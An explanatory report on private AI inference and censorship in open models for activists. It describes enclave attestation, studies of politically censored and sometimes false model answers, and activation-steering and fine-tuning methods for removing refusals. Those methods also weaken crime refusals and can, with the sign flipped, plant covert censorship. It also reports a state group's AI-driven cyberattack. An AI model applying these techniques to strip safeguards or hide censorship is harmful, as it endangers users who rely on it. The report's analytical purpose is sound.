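People whose devices can't hold a large model can use one on sealed hardware. Maple AI, which the foundation funds, already offers this. Maple's App Store listing includes Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. A post on Damus, apparently by the company, describes how the app encrypts a question on the user's device and how the sealed region, or enclave, decrypts it. In general, such a service works as follows:

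1. The company publishes the server's source code. Anyone can build the program from it and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte of the program changes.
2. When the server starts, the hardware calculates the hash of the program it has actually loaded into the enclave. It signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The user's app checks the signature and compares the two hashes. If they differ, the app should refuse to connect.
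4. The app encrypts the question so that only the enclave can read it. The signed proof has to cover the enclave's encryption key as well, or the operator could show a genuine proof and substitute a key of its own.
5. The program in the enclave decrypts the question, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back.

Comparing the hashes in the third step matters most to the journalist. Without it, the hardware could prove it was genuine while running a program that copied every question to the police.

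### What the user still has to trust

The Damus post says users must trust the hardware vendors, Amazon and Nvidia, and the published code. It overstates the protection when it says the hardware prevents any data from leaving the enclave unencrypted. The hardware stops outsiders from reading the enclave's memory, but a program inside could still log users' questions or send them elsewhere. The promise that Maple keeps no logs therefore depends on the code and on someone competent having reviewed it.

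The app that checks the proof can also fail. According to the post, Maple's web version does part of the checking in the user's browser. A browser downloads a page's code from the company, so a company under legal pressure could send one user a page that skips the check. Doing this unnoticed is harder with an installed app, especially if everyone gets the same version.

Even with encryption, the operator may still know who pays and when they connect. Maple reduces this exposure by offering accounts without an email address and accepting bitcoin, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #5* (2025). It also offers anonymous web searches. A search service may not learn who is asking, but it still receives the search terms, which can reveal a lot about a conversation.

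Researchers have broken enclaves by exploiting software bugs and by inferring secrets from patterns in how the processor uses memory. Someone with physical access to a server may also be able to attach equipment to it and recover its keys. In a forum thread, *Privacy using Maple AI*, someone who appears to speak for the company says that attacks require "sophisticated physical exploits". Such a requirement would help protect against a thief, who would have to get into a guarded data centre, but less so against the data centre's owner or a government that can order the owner to cooperate. The same person accepts that a local model with no internet connection is more private.

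Independent audits help with the parts that a hardware proof can't cover. *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure 03.2026* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, 2026) is the security firm Cure53's audit of ExpressAI, a private assistant from the VPN company ExpressVPN. It covered the app, the login system, the enclave and its proof, key handling, and the Amazon server settings, since a mistake in any of these could expose users. An audit can establish that one version of the code is sound, and the hardware proof establishes that the server is running that version, so users need both again after a major update.

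### Censorship inside the weights

Many of the best open models, including Kimi and DeepSeek, come from Chinese companies. Running one in an enclave can keep a question about Tiananmen private, but the model may still refuse to answer it.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 72 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, with only the names of the cities and the government changed.

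| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 22% |

The last row is the most relevant to someone with a laptop, because both models would fit on one. But the row combines an American model with a Chinese one, so it doesn't show how either behaves alone.

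Kimi, for instance, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models also refused 60 per cent of requests that involved organising people and 33 per cent of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54 per cent of organising requests even when the organisers supported the government. King, Pan and Roberts found the same focus on collective action in the censorship of Chinese social media. But the models also refused 42 per cent of requests to criticise the government that involved no organising, so they were less tolerant of criticism than that comparison suggests.

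Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make their models refuse too much because they fear punishment if the models refuse too little. Their experiment can't test this. It also can't distinguish what the companies trained into the weights from what their servers filter out, which matters to someone deciding whether to download a model.

Hosted Chinese services add their own filters. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's service sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Downloading the model removes this filter, and some models then rarely refuse openly. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive questions when the researchers ran it themselves. Alibaba's own web version was much stricter. But DeepSeek's R1 still refused many such questions after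 download.

A model that seldom refuses questions may still answer them falsely. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions in Chinese. The Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent, and the others at most 2.8 per cent. But when asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, one Chinese model called him a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Someone who had never heard of Liu Xiaobo would have no reason to doubt this answer. In a separate study, Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models they tested evaded the request without openly refusing in 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English.

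People who run "DeepSeek" on a laptop are often running a smaller model trained on the answers of DeepSeek's R1. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that R1's censorship passes to such models. It seems to pass only partly, since Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that a version built on Meta's Llama stated far fewer falsehoods than R1.

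Censorship also depends on the type of task. *R1dacted* found no sign of it when R1 was asked to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, although R1 refused direct questions about similar subjects. A journalist with a leaked document may therefore get full help from a model that would refuse direct questions about the same events. Summarising and translating also suit small models, which have limited knowledge.

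An American model avoids most refusals but not every effect of Chinese censorship. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more favourably when people asked in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among the models that gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese. The Chinese text that models learn from includes state media, so even a developer with no wish to please Beijing can pass on some of its views.

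### Removing the censorship

Because anyone can alter open weights, outside groups have tried to undo the censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two approaches used on R1. Some groups trained it further on factual answers to the questions it had refused, and others found and removed the parameters most closely tied to censorship. Groups using each approach reported fewer refusals with little loss of ability.

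García-Ferrero and colleagues, who work for a company that modifies open models, left the weights alone and changed the model's behavior while it ran. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, for questions it refused and questions it answered. In the simplest version of the method, the difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, that roughly represents refusing. They then replaced the activations h in several layers of the model with

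h′ = h + α × s × v,

where s sets the scale and a negative α pushes the model away from refusing. They tested the result on 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics and 100 harmful requests that a model ought to refuse.

| Qwen model | Political questions refused, before and after | Harmful requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| 4 billion, reasoning version | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
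| 4 billion, standard version | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

Some of the political prompts call for insurrection, so García-Ferrero and colleagues considered a refusal rate of 30 to 40 per cent reasonable. By that standard, the method worked on all three models. The large model got worse mainly at engineering questions, where its score fell from 77 to 68 per cent. The small ones kept their scores but became much more likely to help with fraud and other crimes. García-Ferrero and colleagues think that small models represent every kind of refusal in much the same way, which makes it hard to remove only one. If so, the models that fit on a phone are the hardest to uncensor without also weakening their refusals to help with crime.

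A model that no longer refuses sensitive questions may still answer them inaccurately. The search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer such questions and released the result as R1-1776. *R1dacted* compared the two models' answers to 600 prompts, using two other AI models as judges. One judge rated the original more accurate in 62.5 per cent of cases and the other in 58 per cent. In one answer, R1-1776 invented a role in the 1989 protests for the dissident Qin Yongmin. AI judges make mistakes, and the paper promotes a rival method, but the comparison is still a good reason to test an "uncensored" model for accuracy before recommending it to people who can't easily check its answers.

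To measure accuracy more directly, Casademunt and colleagues wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept 90 of those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They then compared its answers with more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model. Training the model to be honest about unrelated subjects was among the most reliable ways to get it to answer the sensitive questions truthfully, though no method removed every false answer.

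They also asked the censored models to judge their own answers. The models detected their own false statements nearly as well as an uncensored model did. An app could run this check automatically after each answer, which would help people who don't know that a subject is sensitive. The check would work better on false statements than on omissions, because a misleading answer can consist entirely of true sentences.

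Further training can therefore remove most refusals, but nobody has shown that it can also remove the falsehoods without any loss. Many users would find it simpler to start with a model from elsewhere. The foundation's newsletter points to small models from the French company Mistral that run offline, and to Olmo 3 from the American institute Ai2, which published its training data and code so that researchers can look for bias.

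### Tampered copies

Altered models are easy to find. Casademunt and colleagues used Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to download an independent publisher's versions with the refusals removed. These alterations were useful, but harmful ones are just as easy to make.

*Steering the CensorShip* (2025) explains that reversing the sign of a single coefficient turns a method for reducing censorship into one for increasing it. García-Ferrero and colleagues tried this on the 80-billion-parameter model and raised its refusal rate on questions about world politics from 25 to nearly 50 per cent with almost no effect on other questions, and to 72 per cent with a modest effect. A censor could build a similar change into a model's weights and distribute the file under its original name, and the model would still write code and cover letters as well as before.

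A hash can reveal such a change. The developer publishes the hash of the genuine file, and the user's computer calculates the hash of the copy from a friend's memory card. If the hashes match, the files are the same. The user should get the published hash from somewhere other than the card, since whoever altered the model could also alter a list of hashes stored there. A digital signature from the developer is better, because an app that already has the developer's public key can check it offline.

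The developer's hash often won't match even a copy that nobody has tampered with. Volunteers make many of the 4-bit versions that fit on phones, and rounding the parameters to 4 bits changes the file. The user then has to trust the volunteer or make the 4-bit version from the original, which is a much larger download. Developers could solve this by publishing and signing their own phone-sized versions.

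A hash also can't show whether the developer built censorship into the original model. Asking a few sensitive questions will expose crude censorship but could easily miss a change limited to one topic. Few casual users will compare hashes by hand, so the app should do it before it opens a model. The app also has to be genuine, and the cloned VPN apps in Russia suggest that fraudsters will copy popular AI apps too.

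### What the Human Rights Foundation funds

The best-known effort to get such tools to activists is the Human Rights Foundation's AI programme, which started in May 2025. Its first director, Craig Vachon, had helped run the company behind the VPN Hotspot Shield, according to the foundation's *HRF’s new AI program is live* (2025). The programme also documents how authoritarian governments use AI against their citizens.

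The Human Rights Foundation announced eight grants from its *AI for Individual Rights Fund* in November 2025, ten in May 2026 and six in November 2026. The fund's rules exclude closed-source tools and typically limit grants to $200,000. If all 24 grants had reached that amount, they would have totaled $4.8 million, about a ninth of the Open Technology Fund's budget for 2025. The true total is probably much lower, because some grants are only large enough to pay for a trip, though the count may miss some grants because grantees can ask the foundation not to announce theirs.

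The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF’s AI Fund Supports 10 Innovative Projects* (2026) indicates whom the fund is for. A developer known as 0xSero is compressing large open models to run on everyday devices. The Ark lets people in East Africa who have no credit card pay for AI by the task, in bitcoin. Enclave would let advocates for political prisoners upload case files to sealed hardware and ask questions about them. The idea came from Berta Valle, a Nicaraguan human rights defender, and a team built the first version at one of the foundation's hackathons. Another project, Gen AI, trains young people and women living under authoritarian governments.

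Some grants support proxies, which relay questions from users to a closed model such as ChatGPT. According to the toolkit, a proxy mixes many people's questions together, so the AI company can't easily tell who asked which. But the company can still read the questions, and one about a brother arrested in a small town may identify the person asking. The foundation's newsletter therefore ranks proxies below enclaves and local models for privacy.

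The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF Announces Support for Projects Advancing AI for Individual Rights* (2025) describes Routstr as a marketplace where people buy and sell access to each other's AI accounts. This may get an activist past a geoblock, but it adds the risk that, as in Russia's resale market, the stranger who passes on a question can read it.

None of the foundation's grant announcements reports how many people use a funded tool, how long they keep using it or whether it has made them safer. The May 2026 announcement says that China Dissent Monitor, which uses AI to find evidence of protests before censors delete it, has recorded more than 14,000 cases. But Freedom House started that project in 2022, and the figure counts what its researchers have collected, so it doesn't show how many people in China an AI tool has protected.

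The foundation's essay on agents claims more than this record supports. It describes an app, built with a company called Finite, that lets activists choose between a leading corporate model and a private one in an enclave. The design is sensible because activists can use the private model for sensitive work and the stronger corporate one for the rest. It would be useful to know how often they choose correctly, since someone in a hurry might paste a list of witnesses into whichever model they used last.

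Evidence is also scarce outside the foundation. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025), a workshop report from Harvard's Ash Center, found that questions remain about how such tools affect what movements achieve.

Some of the missing figures would be easy to collect. Maple could publish its number of active accounts each month without reading any conversations. The makers of Enclave could time how long advocates take to prepare a case with and without the tool. Safety is harder to measure, since nobody can count arrests that didn't happen, but the foundation could pay for an independent audit of each tool before promoting it.

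### Open models also help censors and criminals

Developers who publish a model's weights can't choose who downloads them. Open weights have already helped produce the domestic chatbots that may replace foreign ones in Russia, as Yandex's use of Qwen shows. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts whose users were working on a social media monitoring tool. The tool appeared to run on Meta's open Llama model, and the users claimed that it sent reports on protests to Chinese security services.

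Open models also help criminals and harassers. Someone who runs an image model at home doesn't have to get past a company's filters, and removing a small language model's political refusals can also remove many of its refusals to help with crime. Neighbours of the exiled Hong Kong activist Carmen Lau received letters with sexualised images of her, apparently made with AI, though not necessarily with an open model.

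Defenders of open release reply that states have other ways to get AI. For example, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's closed Claude Code to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, although Anthropic doesn't serve China. By Anthropic's account, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. States can also buy AI from companies. At a conference in Beijing, companies offered police forces speech recognition for minority languages and robots that flag protest banners, and Myanmar's junta gets AI surveillance systems from Chinese firms.

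This is a good reply about rich states. If nobody published another open model, China's police would lose little, while a journalist behind a geoblock could lose their only capable assistant. The reply is weaker about criminals and small agencies that can't pay for a custom system. The provider of a closed model can also watch for misuse and shut down accounts, which nobody can do with a downloaded model.

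Private inference has a similar drawback, since the operator can't read anyone's questions, whether they come from a journalist or a fraudster. The operator could run an automatic filter inside the enclave and include its rules in the published code. Users could then see what the filter blocks, but so could anyone trying to get around it.

Developers can also release narrow tools without releasing their strongest models. Obfsgen's small traffic model, for instance, can't help anyone plan a fraud. A translation or interview transcription program would meet many of a journalist's needs with little added risk. However, the agents the foundation promotes write software and do research, which requires a capable general model. The foundation argues that human rights groups can be sure of access only if strong open models become standard or private inference makes them widely available.

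The strong open models that already exist can't be recalled, so developers can only choose how to release future ones. A developer worried about misuse could publish a small model and offer its strongest one only through private inference. The journalist would lose the strong model whenever the state blocked the connection or the company applied a geoblock, but would still have the small one.
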